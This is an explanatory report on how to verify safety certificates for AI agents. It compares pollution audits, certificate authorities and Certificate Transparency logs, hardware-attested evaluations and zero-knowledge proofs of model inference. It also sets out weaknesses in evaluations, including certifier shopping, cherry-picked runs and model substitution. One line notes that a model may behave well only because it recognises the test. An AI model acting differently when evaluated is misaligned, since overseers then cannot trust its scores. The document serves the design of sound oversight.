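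Honest audits therefore changed what factories did only where a bad report was likely to be expensive. The Center for Democracy and Technology gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The refund agent has no regulator that could cut off its electricity, so its seller would lose money over a failed test only if retailers saw the result and bought something else.

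### What the experiment can't show

The sample was too small to test each part of the new system separately, so the main results are for the whole package. There is some evidence that paying for accuracy helped. The pollution levels that auditors reported fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. But the bonus began at the same time for every factory under the new system, so something else that changed that season could have caused the jump. There is also tentative evidence that the surprise checks helped, since audit firms that had recently had one at a factory under the old system reported more accurately at such factories afterwards.

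The parts probably depend on each other. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can skip the sampling and keep the money saved, or share it with the factory. If auditors are checked but still need factories to hire them, they have a reason to be as lenient as they can without being caught. A scheme that copied only one part shouldn't be expected to produce the same results.

The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors. The researchers, who had no stake in the factories and wanted the experiment to work, assigned the auditors and raised the money for the fund themselves. A permanent system would need an institution that stayed honest for decades and a funder willing to keep paying for it.

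### Repeating a test of an agent

The biggest difference between auditing factories and certifying AI agents is measurement. Two competent people who sample the same chimney ten days apart should get roughly similar readings, and the law sets a limit for those readings. Nobody has agreed on a unit for measuring how safe a refund agent is, or on a limit.

A second tester could still catch invented results by repeating the first one's tests on the same version of the agent, if the agent fails often enough. Suppose a certifier reports no failures in 900 tests. If the agent's true failure rate is 1%, an honest certifier would get that result only about once in 8,500 tries, so a repeat run with nine failures would be strong evidence against the first certifier. If the true rate is 0.1%, an honest certifier would see no failures 41% of the time, so a repeat run with one failure would be weak evidence.

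Repeating the tests also wouldn't reveal an attack that neither tester had thought of.

Copying Gujarat's pay for accuracy directly could even do harm, because accuracy there meant agreement with the second measurement. A certifier that found a new way to trick the refund agent would look inaccurate and earn less if the second tester missed it, so certifiers would learn to run only the tests they expected the second tester to run.

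A failure is much easier to confirm than its absence, because a certifier that finds a trick that makes an agent fail can write it down for the second tester to try. A better rule for agents could therefore pay the certifier a bonus for each serious failure that the second tester reproduces, and deduct money for each one that the second tester finds and the certifier missed. The scheme would have to define "serious" carefully, or certifiers would collect bonuses for trivial faults.

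### The clearinghouse proposal

At least one large AI developer agrees that developers shouldn't pay their own evaluators. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, but said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

Later that month a US policy organisation published a plan for such a system, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse that stands between AI companies and their auditors. It would do three jobs:

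- **Accreditation.** The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and oversee them directly.
- **Funding.** Fees from AI companies that opt in would finance the accredited auditors, including new firms entering the market.
- **Assignment.** The clearinghouse would decide, as a neutral intermediary, which auditor does which audit.

As in the Gujarat experiment, an outside body would assign the auditors, and their pay wouldn't depend on pleasing a particular client. Gujarat's old system already included accreditation, which achieved little by itself. The clearinghouse's oversight of auditing firms would be much more useful if it included unannounced repeat tests.

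Neutral assignment can be done by lottery or by an official who picks the most suitable firm. Gujarat's auditors were more or less interchangeable, so a lottery did not reduce quality. AI evaluators are less interchangeable, since a firm that is good at testing for biological weapons risks may know nothing about refund fraud. The clearinghouse could draw lots among the firms qualified for each job. If three firms qualified and one was lenient, the seller would get the lenient one a third of the time, whereas a seller free to choose could get it every time. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as is probably true of large AI developers.

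The voluntary fees are a weaker point, since developers could opt out, whereas the factories in Gujarat couldn't choose which system they were in. A developer that can stop paying has some leverage over the clearinghouse, though none over an individual auditor. If five developers contributed equally, any one of them could remove 20% of the budget by leaving after a harsh report. Multi-year commitments would weaken that threat. Developers that expect bad results may also never join, although buyers could take that as a warning if most of the others had joined.

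### Cost, expertise and capture

Duflo and colleagues estimate the extra cost in Gujarat at about $1,300 per factory, including cleaning up, against benefits of $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. Work on advanced AI can cost far more. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that one investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units by which developers charge for running a model. OpenAI paid for the credits that the evaluation organisation METR used to investigate a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. Repeating a fifth of such investigations in full would add $80,000 to the average bill. Testing a refund agent should be much cheaper because it does one narrow job, but a small seller might still struggle to pay its share.

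Free credits from the developer are also a kind of payment, and a developer could be slow to give more to an evaluator it disliked. A common fund could buy the credits instead, which may be one of its more useful roles in investigations of this size.

Expertise is a harder problem than money. To accredit auditors, the clearinghouse has to know what good work looks like, but AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Detailed standards written now might keep out the firms with the best new methods. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a similar common fund, under which assessors would need a record of finding weaknesses in AI systems and strong internal security. The plan would also list approved methods but allow them to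 change. A track record is easier to judge than a method, but relying on it favours established firms, and the Federation wants to bring in new ones.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative that doesn't need an agreed measurement. It relies on the incentive AIUC's founders cite, which is that a lenient insurer loses money on claims. Insurance should work quite well for refund fraud, where the losses arrive within weeks, but it would work badly for rare disasters, which may produce no claims for years and then more than any insurer can pay.

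A clearinghouse also shares the main weakness of a single certifier, because anyone who captured it could affect every certificate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raises this concern about proposals modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises US stockbrokers. FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from the industry, but critics worry that the public governors develop their own conflicts of interest over time. The Council also warns that a body with access to every leading developer's unreleased models would be a prime target for spies. A clearinghouse could reduce that danger by sending auditors to the developers instead of holding the models itself, though its test results would still be valuable to spies.

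Politicians, like companies, could capture the body that runs the fund. The Federation of American Scientists itself says that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and partisan influence on them is growing. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that without truly independent agencies, an AI supervisor will follow the party in power, whichever department it belongs to. Putting the fund under a non-profit, as the plan in Tech Policy Press would, gives some protection, but a non-profit can't compel anyone to take part.

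Assignment is the clearinghouse's easiest job to protect. The clearinghouse could publish the list of qualified auditors for each audit, then pick one using a random number it doesn't control, such as the result of the next national lottery. Anyone could repeat the calculation to check that the right firm got the job. But a captured clearinghouse could still keep a strict auditor off the list, so the clearinghouse would also need to publish its reasons for each refusal and let the firm appeal to a court.

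## Website certificates: many certifiers and public logs of what they issue

Hundreds of companies can certify any website, and the website's owner chooses among them, whereas a clearinghouse would put one body in charge of who examines whom. After a serious failure in 2011, engineers kept the web's arrangement but added public logs where anyone can look up the certificates each company has issued.

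### What a browser accepts

When a shopper visits the retailer's website, the browser must check that it has reached the retailer and not someone who has intercepted the connection. The site presents a certificate, which ties its domain name, say shop.example, to a public key that the browser uses to set up an encrypted connection. The certifiers, called certificate authorities (CAs), check that an applicant controls the domain before issuing a certificate. According to the website of Certificate Transparency, the project that organises the public logs, the CA might ask the applicant to add a random value to the domain's entry in the internet's address book, which only someone in control of the domain can do.

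For the basic kind of certificate, the certificate authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain. A fraudster who registers shop-refunds.example can get a valid certificate for it, because the fraudster does control that domain. The certificate is not evidence that the site's owner behaves well. Control of a domain is a much narrower claim than "this refund agent is safe", and it is far easier to verify correctly.

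Each browser comes with a list of CAs that its maker trusts, called a root store. *Operation Black Tulip*, a report written after the 2011 failure by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, put the number of CAs on a browser's list at about 600. The browser accepts a certificate for any site from any of these CAs. Even if the retailer used the most careful CA on the list, the browser would still accept a certificate for shop.example from the least careful one.

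### The DigiNotar breach

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that issued certificates for ordinary websites and for the Dutch government. On 1 November 2010, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that DigiNotar's management system for issuing certificates complied with two European standards. Less than eight months later, on 17 June 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers.

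*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the Dutch security firm Fox-IT's report on its investigation, found that the intruder reached the CA servers on 1 July and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, after a routine check that had stopped working started working again. It revoked the rogue certificates it could find, and by the end of the month its staff believed they had contained the intrusion. DigiNotar did not promptly tell its customers or the government.

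DigiNotar had missed a certificate for Google's sites. In August somebody used it to impersonate Google, probably to read people's email. The investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, though addresses are only a rough guide to the number of people. On 28 August a Gmail user posted a warning that the Chrome browser had displayed. Chrome had an extra check for Google's own certificates, so it could recognise a false one. For most other websites, browsers had nothing to compare a certificate with.

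The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates, including some in the names of Skype, Facebook, the CIA and Mossad. They could not rule out others, even where the logs had no suspicious entries, because the intruder had taken over all eight CA servers and DigiNotar generally kept its logs on those same servers.

DigiNotar had no record of the forged Google certificate. A browser can query a CA's server to check whether the CA has revoked a certificate. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) explains that the normal answer for a certificate with no record was "good", so the forged certificate passed the check. On 1 September DigiNotar changed the server to reject any certificate that wasn't on a list of known valid ones.

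Because nobody could list every bad certificate, browser makers stopped trusting any of DigiNotar's certificates, including the genuine ones on Dutch government websites. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

### What the audit missed

The CA servers were in a very secure room, but they all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and password gave access to all of them. According to Prins, the password was weak enough to guess by brute force. The public web servers ran outdated software, and the servers Fox-IT investigated had no antivirus protection. An auditor could have found these faults without great expertise.

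In the Mozilla forum thread *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, Schultze (2011) asked whether Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, would keep accepting audits from PricewaterhouseCoopers. The reply was "TBD". Another participant offered three possible explanations for the failed audit: the standard let a company with major weaknesses pass, DigiNotar hid things from the auditors, or the auditors did a bad job. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the participants couldn't tell which applied. Schultze suggested that Mozilla should have required more of the audit documents, since it received only a one-page statement.

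A participant who had worked as an auditor doubted that more documents would help. He thought the auditors would always have a plausible story, and that any rival firm reviewing their work would want to limit the damage to the industry. Lucas Adamski proposed judging auditors by results instead. If a CA passed an audit and then suffered a breach, Mozilla might reject that auditor's reports for six months. The ban would last a year after a second case and be permanent after a third.

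The proposal is attractive because nobody has to judge the quality of an audit, but it would penalize auditors for having many clients. If every CA had a 1% chance of a breach each year, an auditor with 40 CA clients would expect a breach among them every two and a half years, however careful it was, while an auditor with two would expect one every 50 years. A fairer rule would compare each auditor's failures with the number of clients it had passed. Certifiers of refund agents would need the same correction, because otherwise a certifier would look worse simply for having certified more agents.

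### Security set by the weakest certifier

ENISA concluded that the security of encrypted web connections equals that of the weakest CA. Suppose each of 600 CAs has a 0.1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, and that breaches are independent. The chance of at least one is

$$1-(0.999)^{600} \approx 45\%.$$

A website can't protect itself by choosing its certificate authority (CA) carefully, because an attacker can seek a certificate for the site from a different CA. ENISA points out that websites therefore have little incentive to pay for a more secure one. A retailer would face the same weakness if it accepted refund agents passed by any certifier on an approved list, except that the agent's seller would look for the weakest certifier, through certifier shopping, rather than an outsider trying to attack somebody else's site.

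A weak CA is also harder to remove if it is large. Comodo, which had about a quarter of the market, suffered a similar attack in March 2011. ENISA suggests that CAs of that size may be too large to fail, since removing one would break a large part of the web.

### How Certificate Transparency works

Certificate Transparency began in 2013 after failures at DigiNotar and other certificate authorities (CAs), according to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*. The logs described in its specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, let the people affected by a wrong certificate find out about it, but don't stop a CA from issuing one.

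1. The retailer asks a CA for a certificate, and the CA checks that the retailer controls the domain.
2. The CA creates a precertificate. This contains everything that will be in the certificate, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
3. The CA sends the precertificate to several public logs. Each returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
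4. The CA puts the receipts into the final certificate, signs it and sends it to the retailer.
5. The shopper's browser checks the receipts. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires receipts from two logs for certificates that last up to 180 days and from three for longer ones, with at least two separate operators among them. Without these the certificate doesn't work in Chrome.
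6. Programs called monitors read the logs and alert the retailer to any new certificate for its domain.

Each log stores its entries in a hash tree (also called a Merkle tree), which lets outsiders check that the operator hasn't tampered with old entries. The operator computes a hash, or fingerprint, of each entry, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single value remains. With four entries whose fingerprints are $h_0$ to $h_3$, this value, called the root, is

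$$R_4 = H\big(H(h_0,h_1),\,H(h_2,h_3)\big).$$

The operator signs the root and publishes it. Changing any entry would change the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies $h_3$ and $H(h_0,h_1)$. Anyone who has the entry can then compute the root and compare it with the published one. In a log with a billion entries, the proof needs only about 30 fingerprints, which typically take up less than a kilobyte.

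The same structure shows that the log only ever grows. When three more entries arrive, the new root is

$$R_7 = H\big(R_4,\;H(H(h_4,h_5),\,h_6)\big).$$

A monitor that kept $R_4$ asks the operator for the second part, combines it with $R_4$ and checks that the result is $R_7$. If it is, the first four entries are unchanged, because an operator that had deleted or edited one of them couldn't supply a second part that gave $R_7$.

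But an operator could keep two versions of a log that both pass these checks, and show one to browsers and the other to monitors. Laurie and colleagues say that people therefore still have to trust each log. Chrome reduces the danger by requiring receipts from two operators, because both would have to cheat to hide the same certificate. Until 2022, one of the receipts had to come from a log that Google ran. O'Brien (2022), in *Chrome CT Policy Update*, announced that Chrome would drop this requirement.

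### What the logs have caught

The logs have revealed problems at a large number of CAs, many of which didn't know about them, according to *Certificate Transparency* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Audits had been poorly suited to finding such errors because, as the Certificate Transparency project explains, they tended to look at a CA's operational practices and past performance rather than at whether its certificates were technically correct.

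But logs help only if someone reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates without Cloudflare's permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service that Cloudflare runs for looking up domain names. Cloudflare had helped to launch Certificate Transparency, but its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) acknowledges that the company learned of the certificates from outsiders. Zhang (2025) posted one of the outside reports, *Incident Report*, to a public mailing list on 3 September, about a year and a half after Fina issued the first certificate.

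Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing, Red Hot Cyber reports, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. Chrome, Firefox and Safari didn't trust Fina, but Microsoft did, according to CyberInsider, so Windows and the Edge browser would have accepted the certificates. Cloudflare helped to build the logs and still missed an entry about its own address, so a small retailer can't count on finding a bad entry about its refund agent without help.

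### Browser makers as the final judges

A log can expose a bad CA, but the browser maker has to remove it from the list of CAs its browser trusts.

Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) sets the conditions for staying on Chrome's list of trusted certificate authorities (CAs). A CA must have a full audit every year and publicly report every incident, however minor it seems. It can't assume that Google's trust will transfer to a new owner. Since 15 June 2026, it has also had to log each precertificate before issuing the certificate. Google decides at its sole discretion which CAs stay, based on whether a CA's value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of keeping it.

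Entrust, a long-established CA, failed this test in 2024. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures, unkept promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress after incidents. Unlike DigiNotar, Entrust had not suffered a break-in. Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* quotes Entrust's chief executive telling customers that the events had "no security implications". Google acted on a pattern of conduct before it had led to any known disaster.

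Chrome stopped accepting Entrust certificates issued after 11 November 2024, but older ones continued to work until they expired. Apple and Mozilla set their own cut-off dates later the same month, according to DigiCert, a competing CA. Cloudflare reports that Entrust then arranged to supply its customers with certificates from another CA, SSL.com.

The gradual cut-off depends on the logs. A CA can write any date in its own certificates, but the log's operator sets the date on a receipt, so Chrome relies on the receipts. A gradual cut-off is much less disruptive than the removal of DigiNotar in 2011, when browsers rejected all of its certificates, and it probably makes browser makers more willing to remove CAs. Google removed two more CAs, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, in the same way the next year (Google, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, 2025). An accreditation body cannot suspend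 a large certifier this gradually, because the certifier's existing customers have to move within months.

Browser makers also have better incentives than most of the overseers in the other cases. Their users suffer when a CA fails, and unlike accreditation bodies, they don't depend on fees from the organizations they oversee. More than anyone else on the web, they choose CAs on behalf of everyone who relies on certificates.

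The browser makers' power to remove CAs has its own dangers. Google runs a CA, Google Trust Services, so it is judging its competitors, and a company that is removed has no obvious way to appeal. The public incident reports are a partial safeguard, since anyone can read them and decide whether a removal was fair. The existence of several browser makers is another. If Google had removed Entrust for commercial reasons, Apple and Mozilla would have had little reason to follow within three weeks.

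### Combining the verdicts of three certifiers

A browser needs only one CA's approval, which is tolerable for a simple fact such as who controls a domain. Whether a refund agent is safe is a more uncertain judgement, so the retailer might want several certifiers to agree.

With three certifiers that each miss 10% of dangerous agents independently, requiring all three passes instead of one cuts the share approved from 27.1% to 0.1%. Suppose instead that half of each certifier's misses come from a shared blind spot, perhaps because all three use the same published collection of attacks. Then 5% of dangerous agents have a flaw that none of the three can find. Each certifier must miss about 5.3% of the remaining 95% to bring its total to 10%, and if those misses are independent, the chance that all three pass a dangerous agent is

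$$0.05 + 0.95 \times (0.053)^3 \approx 5.0\%.$$

That is about 50 times the figure for independent errors, although each certifier is as accurate as before. The table compares three rules. The last column assumes that each certifier also wrongly refuses 10% of safe agents, independently of the others.

| Passes required | Dangerous agents approved, independent errors | Dangerous agents approved, shared blind spot | Safe agents refused |
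|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27.1% | 19.2% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 5.0% | 27.1% |

If errors are independent, requiring all three passes can be justified, at least where a mistake would be very harmful. With the shared blind spot, moving from two passes to three keeps out less than one more dangerous agent in a hundred but refuses about 24 more safe agents in a hundred. Sellers could repair or resubmit the refused agents, but the delay would cost them money, and most of them would have done nothing wrong.

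Adding more certifiers of the same kind doesn't help either, because even a hundred of them would all miss the 5%. But replacing one of the three with a certifier that also missed 10% of dangerous agents, but whose misses were unrelated to the others' blind spot, would cut the chance that all three passed a dangerous agent from 5.0% to about 0.5%. So the retailer should care more about how differently the certifiers tested an agent than about how many certificates it has.

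A scheme owner could measure the overlap by planting flaws in agents and giving the same agents to all three certifiers. If each certifier missed ten of 100 flaws and their errors were independent, all three would rarely miss the same flaw. If all three missed the same five, they would share a blind spot. This test can't measure a blind spot that the people planting the flaws also share.

### A public register for AI agents

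Laurie and colleagues note that their mechanism could log any kind of data, so a register of agent certificates would be technically straightforward. A certifier would record the version and configuration of the agent it examined, the standard it applied, and the result. The retailer could then check that a certificate was genuine and covered the agent on offer, and nobody could backdate or delete an entry without being detected.

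The register should also include refusals. The web's logs are nearly complete because browsers reject certificates without receipts. Nothing comparable would force refusals into the register, since no seller will show one to a buyer. Certifiers could instead follow the model of the precertificate and register each engagement before testing begins, and a certificate would be valid only if it carried the receipt from that registration. If no certificate followed within about three months, buyers could see that the seller had failed or given up. The rules would have to ban unregistered trial runs, or sellers would shop around for a certifier before registering.

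Site operators wanted to keep some domain names out of the web's certificate logs. Sellers of agents would have a stronger reason to want secrecy, because fraudsters could learn how to attack an agent from a detailed record of why a certifier refused it. But a log entry with only the agent's name and version, the certifier and the date of the refusal would be enough to expose certifier shopping without describing the flaw.

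DigiNotar's server shows the danger of a wrong default when checking whether a certificate has been withdrawn. If a retailer asks about a certificate that the register has no record of, the register should report that the agent isn't certified. The retailer's software, or a payment company that handles the refunds, could check the register automatically before letting the agent run, much as a browser checks a website on every visit. Without an automatic check, withdrawing a certificate would have little effect on a retailer that had already bought the agent.

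Chrome's gradual cut-off would work less well for AI agents. Google could let Entrust's old certificates stay valid because it had no particular reason to think they named the wrong domain owners. If a certifier lost its approval for passing dangerous agents, its old certificates would be the main worry, and somebody would have to retest the agents it had certified.

The biggest difference between website certificates and agent certification is who can recognise a mistake. The retailer knows which certificates it has ordered for shop.example, so if another appears in the logs, it can tell that something is wrong. Cloudflare needed outsiders to point out the entries for 1.1.1.1, but the mistake was indisputable once it looked. A wrong safety verdict on a refund agent, however, looks just like a right one. The seller might know the verdict is wrong, but it profits from the error. A hardware-signed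 statement could prove that the certifier's test ran as described, but the test might still have missed the flaw.

The first sign of a wrong verdict may therefore be a run of fraudulent refunds. The register would be more useful if retailers could report such losses against the certificate, confidentially if necessary. Suppose two certifiers had each passed 200 similar refund agents, and retailers had reported serious fraud involving 4 of the first certifier's agents and 24 of the second's. No single report would prove a verdict wrong, since any certifier will miss some flaws, but the next retailer would have good reason to prefer the first certifier.

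## Attested safety tests: what cryptography proves about an AI agent

A public register could show the retailer which agent a certifier said it had tested, but not whether the certifier ran the test, or ran it on that agent. Two kinds of cryptographic evidence can fill much of this gap. One is a record of the test signed by special hardware, and the other is a mathematical proof that needs no special hardware. In under three years, researchers have gone from producing such proofs for toy models to producing them for a language model with 400 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

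### How an attested test works

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that runs code its operator cannot read or alter, and that can sign a statement of what it ran. The processor encrypts the area's memory and signs with a key that should never leave the chip, so even the server's owner shouldn't be able to read that memory or forge a statement.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this hardware to cases where the seller won't share its model, the certifier won't share its questions, and neither fully trusts the company whose computers they use. Despite the title, the system runs evaluations, meaning that it puts questions to a model and scores the answers.

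1. The certifier agrees the test program and questions with a regulator.
2. The trusted execution environment starts from public software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement of which software it loaded, together with the key.
3. The seller checks this statement, encrypts its model so that only this environment can open it, and sends it in. The certifier does the same with its test program and questions.
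4. The environment runs the test in isolation, so that a malicious model or test program can't tamper with the record, and produces a single score.
5. The environment computes a fingerprint of the model and another of the test program and questions. The hardware signs the fingerprints and the score, and the signed statement goes into a public log.
6. When the retailer later uses the model, another trusted execution environment loads it, compares its fingerprint with the one in the log, and shuts down if they differ. Each reply then carries a signature that ties together the model, the retailer's prompt, the reply and the test score.

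With the last step in place, the retailer's payment system could refuse any refund without a valid signature. If a fraudulent refund still got through, the signed reply would show which model had approved it, and that would help the retailer in a dispute with the seller or an insurer.

A signature protects only the data that was signed. The pseudocode in *Attestable Audits* includes the two fingerprints in the signed data but omits the score, which the environment publishes separately. This is presumably a mistake, because the signed statement covers the result according to the paper's text. But if a program followed the pseudocode exactly, someone could replace the score with a better one and the signature would still be valid.

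### The 2025 prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and tested Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They used 500 prompts from each of three standard collections: multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, articles to summarise, and user messages. Only the user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies, have much to do with safety.

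The hardware they chose had limited memory and couldn't use a graphics processor (GPU), which normally runs AI models. So they compressed the model, storing each parameter in about 4 bits instead of 16, and ran it on an ordinary processor.

| | Compressed model, protected processor | Full model, ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to a reference summary | 0.47 | 0.58 |
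| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens (pieces of words) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

Prices reported by Schnabl and colleagues show that the test cost about 48 times as much with the protection switched on as it did on a GPU. They give the overhead as 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the same work on an unprotected processor, which cost $2.61 per 100,000 tokens.

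This overhead is tolerable because a test has to run only once per version. Suppose a certifier tested the refund agent on 5,000 scenarios of 1,000 tokens each. At the prototype's speed, one machine would take 31 days and cost $290, while the GPU would take seven hours and cost $6. The certifier could rent 31 machines and finish in a day for the same $290. Schnabl and colleagues expect protected GPUs to cut the overhead to about five times. Such GPUs existed in 2025, but the protection couldn't yet extend across several of them, so the largest models didn't fit.

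The design lets a seller compress its model inside a trusted execution environment, which signs a statement linking the full model to the compressed one. The certifier tests the compressed model but the seller serves the full one, so the retailer's signed replies carry a score from a different version of the model.

Whether this matters probably depends on the danger. When Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model to 8, 4 and 2 bits, it gave 11, 12 and 10 toxic replies to the 500 prompts. They suggest that compression may have little effect on toxicity, but a test this size would probably miss an increase from 2% to 3%. The multiple-choice scores fell noticeably, partly because the compressed model gave more answers that the scoring program couldn't read. A retailer would want a test of the version it will use.

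### Reading one signed result

Suppose the refund agent runs on exactly this compressed copy of Llama 3.1, and the seller shows the retailer the signed toxicity result, which has five parts.

| Part of the statement | What it proves | What the retailer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the software in the trusted execution environment | This program controlled the test | Whether anyone competent has checked the program for faults |
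| Fingerprint of the model | The test used this exact copy of Llama | Which tools and instructions the refund agent adds to it |
| Fingerprint of the test program and questions | The model faced these 500 prompts | Whether customers and fraudsters send anything similar |
| Score: 2.4% toxic replies | The program counted 12 toxic replies | Whether 2.4% is low enough, and whether the program counted correctly |
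| Hardware signature | A genuine chip signed the other four parts | Whether somebody tampered with the chip |

The retailer can be confident that this model got this score on this test. The seller can't have invented the score or tested a better model instead.

But the score may not predict harm. A second, smaller AI model classified which replies were toxic, and the signature covers its classifications whether or not a person would agree with them. Toxicity also has little to do with refunds, since an agent can be polite and still pay a fraudulent refund.

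The refund agent is also very different from what the environment tested. In the toxicity test, the model received one message at a time, with an instruction to be a helpful assistant. It had no returns policy, customer records or payment tool. The test covered only the model, one of the parts that Reid and colleagues say make up an agent.

A scheme owner would also have to choose a pass mark. If every model scoring below 3% passed, this one would qualify, and the hardware could sign the word "pass" alongside the score. The hardware could do the same if the mark were 30%, so its signature wouldn't show whether the mark was strict enough.

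The statement also leaves out how many times the seller ran the test. The public log stops a seller from picking its luckiest result only if every run must appear in it, including abandoned ones. A genuine score can still mislead if the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

### Proofs that need no special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody did a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs. For an AI model, the secret input is usually the weights. The seller publishes a fingerprint of the weights. The seller then turns the model's arithmetic into a very large set of equations and proves that it knows weights that match the fingerprint and produce the stated answer to the stated question. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip.

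South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to test results. For each test question $x$ they published

$$(x,\; f(x),\; \pi,\; H(W)),$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer, $\pi$ is the proof and $H(W)$ is the fingerprint of the weights $W$. If every item has the same fingerprint, one model gave all the answers, and a buyer can work out the score by counting the correct ones. A seller that wants to hide the answers can add another proof that reveals only the total.

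The models were tiny by current standards. For a simple network that reads handwritten digits, the proofs for the whole test set totaled less than 100 megabytes. The method also worked on nanoGPT, a small language model, but each token needed its own proof, so long replies took a lot of computation.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) introduced ZkAudit, which covers the earlier step of training. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes two stages. First, the seller publishes fingerprints of its training data and weights, with a proof that training on the data produced the weights. Later, a certifier can ask almost any precise question about the data or the model, and the seller provides the answer with another proof. For example, the certifier could ask whether its test questions were in the training data, in which case a high score might only reflect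 memorization.

The proof wouldn't show that the data were good, because someone could have planted harmful examples before the seller took the fingerprint. ZkAudit handled image classifiers and left language models to future work. According to the survey, proving training is still much harder than proving that a finished model gave a particular answer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a later paper on proofs of training, covers language models of up to 13 billion parameters. One check on the largest model took 131 seconds but covered only 512 tokens, a tiny fraction of the text in a training run.

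Proofs of answers have advanced much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed the 2024 system zkLLM at 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving every step of a 32-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. FlashProve, which Anthropic's researchers developed with outside academics, handles a 400-billion-parameter model, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

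| System | Model | Time to prove | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (about 17 billion in use for any one token) | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

Sable suits open models, because about 20,000 of its proofs could reveal a secret model's weights. FlashProve keeps the weights secret, and checking one of its proofs takes about 17 seconds. At FlashProve's speed, one GPU could process the refund test's 5 million tokens in about 13 hours.

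These systems prove less than one would expect from their headline figures. Solberg notes that by default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely next token. An option checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also accepts a reply that somebody has cut short. If the refund agent writes "I can refund this once a manager approves", the proof would still be valid for "I can refund this". Sable checks the whole reply, including where it ends.

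Both systems also run a modified copy of the model, because exact proofs need whole numbers and models normally use decimals. Sable's copy of Qwen2.5 produced the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. So a seller has to serve the modified copy for the proof to apply, much as with the compressed Llama.

Bugs are possible too. FlashProve's designers used Lean, a proof-checking program, to prove that their protocol is sound, but Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all match. Outsiders can at least examine FlashProve's code. In August 2026 the start-up Attestable announced proofs for a model with 31 billion parameters, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the company hadn't named its proof system or released anything that would let others repeat its measurements. A buyer would have had to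 take the company's word that the proofs worked.

### Testing once and checking later

FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary use of the same model. That is practical for a certifier running one test, but hardly practical for a seller answering every customer's message. Without some check on later replies, the retailer knows that a safe model exists but not whether the replies come from that model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money.

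South and colleagues suggest an arrangement that requires fewer proofs. The agent replies immediately and the seller keeps a record. The retailer later picks some of the replies at random and demands proofs, which the seller can't produce if it used a different model. As with a run of safety tests without failures, 300 successful checks would mean the retailer could be 95% confident that the seller had substituted another model for no more than 1% of replies. The retailer has to choose the replies after the agent has sent them, because otherwise the seller could use the certified model only when it expected a check.

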